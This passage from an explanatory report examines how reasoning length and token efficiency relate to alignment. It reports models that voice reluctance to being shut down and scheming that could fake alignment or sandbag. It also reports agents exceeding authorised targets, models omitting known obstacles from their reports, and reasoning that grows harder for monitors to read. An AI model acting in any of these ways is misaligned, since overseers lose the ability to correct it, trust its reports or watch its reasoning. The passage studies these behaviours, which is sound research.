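| Arena-Hard | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 67.2% | 66.7% | 71.1% | 67.3% | 65.9% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 75.0% | 75.2% | 80.1% | 75.1% | 72.3% | 81.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.8% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 67.3% | 65.2% | 66.7% |
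| MMLU-Pro | 77.8% | 74.5% | 75.7% | 76.2% | 74.8% | 75.5% |

The 20% saving was for the unified model on LiveCodeBench v6. Its accuracy barely changed, so tokens per correct answer fell by about 19%. Wang and colleagues report that later stages fully recovered most of the losses on reasoning tests. This is true of mathematics and programming, but neither model regained its earlier MMLU-Pro score, and GPQA-Diamond scores also finished slightly lower.

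The 8,000-token response limit is a weaker explanation for the saving here than it was for RLHF, because the unified model wrote no reasoning traces during this stage for the limit to cut short. Other features of the training could have shortened its reasoning. The model practised direct answers for about 3,000 steps, which may have made it terser in general. Some instructions may also have asked for short answers, as the 300-word limit does. The stage also lowered the model's entropy, meaning its choice of words became less varied, and Wang and colleagues mention this change together with the shorter traces.

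For the dedicated thinking models, the limit did apply to reasoning. It was 8,000 tokens in the first part of the stage and 16,000 in the second. The team excluded longer responses from training, which alone could have made the models' reasoning shorter.

One could separate these causes by repeating the unified model's training with the same requests, limit and number of steps, but without the constraints and with a reward only for helpfulness. If its reasoning again became 20% shorter, practice without thinking would be the likely cause. If it didn't, the case for obedience would be much stronger.

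### When longer reasoning makes distraction worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In the simplest task, they mention an apple and an orange, include as many as five irrelevant probability statements or pieces of Python code, and ask how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. They requested different amounts of reasoning from the models. They also let the models choose how long to reason, sampled five responses to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest.

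Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. Its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code when the researchers requested more reasoning. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and with the code it became more accurate as it reasoned for longer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five probability statements fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, but only when it chose the length itself. A response whose length the model chose may be long because the model has already made a mistake. Claude's results are better evidence that more reasoning lowers accuracy, because the researchers requested the lengths.

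In the traces, a model starts on the irrelevant details, considers the simple answer, and then returns to the details, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. Traces also got longer as the researchers added distractors, so distraction increased token use as well as errors.

Familiar wording can distract a model too. One question gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models tried to apply the mathematics of the birthday paradox. Adding more distractors made o3 more accurate on such questions, probably because the paradox became harder to recognise.

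In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor, when it answered without reasoning, but gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned more. Adding examples of other students and their grades to the prompt largely corrected this, so a better prompt can keep a model focused on the relevant facts without further training.

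Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures. On standard arithmetic tests, including one whose problems contain irrelevant sentences, longer reasoning did not lower accuracy. Gema and colleagues did not train any model to ignore distractors. Such training might save tokens and prevent errors on cluttered prompts, but a model could also learn to write a long assessment of what is relevant.

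The same experiments tested whether models said they were willing to be turned off. In one question, the model read that its developers had built a better assistant and had decided to unplug it, then chose between accepting the decision and objecting. As reasoning got longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 it rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it stayed at 71–72%.

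Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about its survival when it answered without reasoning, but with a large reasoning budget it often described a reluctance to stop, while doubting whether the feeling was real. These are answers to a multiple-choice question and may not predict what a model would do, but they show that shortening a model's reasoning, with no other change, can make it appear more or less aligned, depending on the model. Results on most of the other safety tasks were flat or too noisy to interpret.

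### Agents that think instead of acting

An agent can often find something out by running code, and reasoning about the likely result is a poor substitute. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 19 models that tried to fix real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The paper uses "overthinking" to mean relying on internal reasoning instead of feedback from the computer, not reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping.

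Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the log of each attempt, without being told whether the fix had worked, and scored it from 0 to 10. It gave high scores to agents that planned endlessly, issued several dependent commands without waiting for the results, or quit because they had predicted an outcome instead of testing it. Four experts scored 20 of the logs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

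Models with higher overthinking scores fixed fewer bugs. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, a ratio of about 1.6, although the paper's text describes it as nearly three. The correlation doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures, because a weak agent may turn to planning after its commands fail.

The score is also a poor guide to token use. OpenAI's o1 scored 2.77 at low effort and 2.43 at high effort, so it overthought slightly more at the setting that used fewer reasoning tokens. (The paper reports a 35% difference, but these averages give 14%.) An agent that quits too soon also gets a high score, though it uses few tokens.

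Cuadron and colleagues then ran o1 several times at low effort and kept the attempt with the lowest score. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| o1 setting | Bugs fixed | Cost | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| High effort, one attempt | 29.1% | $1,400 | $48 |
| Low effort, one attempt | 21.0% | $400 | $19 |
| Low effort, chosen from two | 27.3% | $800 | $29 |
| Low effort, chosen from three | 30.3% | $1,200 | $40 |

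Choosing at random would fix about 21% of the bugs, so the score is useful. Three low-effort attempts fixed slightly more bugs than one high-effort attempt and cost 14% less. But these costs are exact multiples of a single run's cost, so they seem to omit the judge, which has to read every log.

This experiment involved no training either. The nearest hint that training could help comes from function calling, a built-in format that some models learn to use to request tools. When high-effort o1 used this format, it fixed 47.7% of the bugs instead of 29.1%, and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole improvement, because it raised o1's score on a separate test of tool use only from 36% to 41%.

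### The computation a hidden aim would need

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a model with the right goals to be more efficient. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether models might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later. It discusses what he calls the speed argument. A model whose goal is to do its task can start on it directly, while a scheming model must first keep track of its real goal and work out that performing well serves that goal for now. These extra steps use computation without improving the result, so if training favours models that get the same result with less computation, it should favour the model without a hidden goal.

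The main weakness of the argument is that the difference may be tiny. Carlsmith accepts that the effect could be "in the noise" compared with everything else that influences training. Suppose a scheming model writes 50 extra tokens in a trace of 10,000. A reward for correctness alone would be unchanged. Under GR³'s length penalty for mathematics, a correct response of average length gets a reward of 0.752, and one that is 0.5% longer gets 0.751. Ordinary variation in length between attempts would usually change the reward by much more than that.

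The model might not write those steps. A network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token whatever it is computing, so the model could pursue a hidden aim without generating more text. It could also behave well out of habit, rarely reasoning about why. Some schemes would use fewer tokens, such as deliberately giving up early on a task to hide an ability.

A token count is therefore weak evidence about a model's aims. A length penalty could even remove the written signs of a hidden aim without removing the aim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a related habit that does appear in writing, in which a model considers how it will be graded or rewarded. Counting the tokens in such passages would give a rough estimate of the compute used for the part of this reasoning that models write down.

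### Token savings and alignment in OpenAI's latest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post from September 2026, reports gains in efficiency and alignment side by side.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Success on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test | 30.3% | 42.4%, with substantially fewer output tokens |
| Score and time per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use | 65.7% in about 75 minutes | 72.6% in about 40 minutes |
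| Went beyond the authorised target in a difficult or impossible task | 48% | 0% |
| Unsafe outcomes in computer use | 22.0% | 2.4% |

OpenAI also says that Astra keeps to its goal better than earlier models. Those models sometimes treated a new message from the user as a new task and dropped the original request, whereas Astra can answer a side question and then continue the original task. An agent that keeps to its goal should waste fewer steps, so the gains in efficiency and in keeping to the goal could well have a common cause.

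But OpenAI's launch post attributes Astra's abilities to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and doesn't separate their effects. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a second post for business customers, explains the savings more directly, saying that OpenAI trained the model to complete tasks with fewer tokens and retries. The 0% figure also needs careful reading because, as OpenAI warns in the system card's change log, observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

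The later GPT-6.2 Astra was more efficient than GPT-6 Astra, without a matching gain in alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI found the new model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Because the price per token had fallen by only a fifth, the new model must have used less than 42% as many tokens, if the mix of input and output stayed the same.

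*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, in which both 6.2 models score close to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but are more likely to omit known obstacles when they report on their work. Confessions are meant to expose such omissions. A developer can evidently make a model much cheaper to run without making it more aligned, although this doesn't rule out savings from alignment training.

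Some early testers complained that GPT-6.2 still strayed from its tasks, either by looping unproductively or by stopping too soon (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). OpenAI believes that some of these testers missed last-minute improvements. Loops increase the token count. Stopping too soon lowers it, but the user may then have to pay for another attempt.

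Shorter reasoning can also make a model harder to oversee. When OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring in tests, it found the model's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's greater control over what it writes and partly to its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. On simpler tasks, shortening the reasoning to save tokens may remove some that a monitor would have used.
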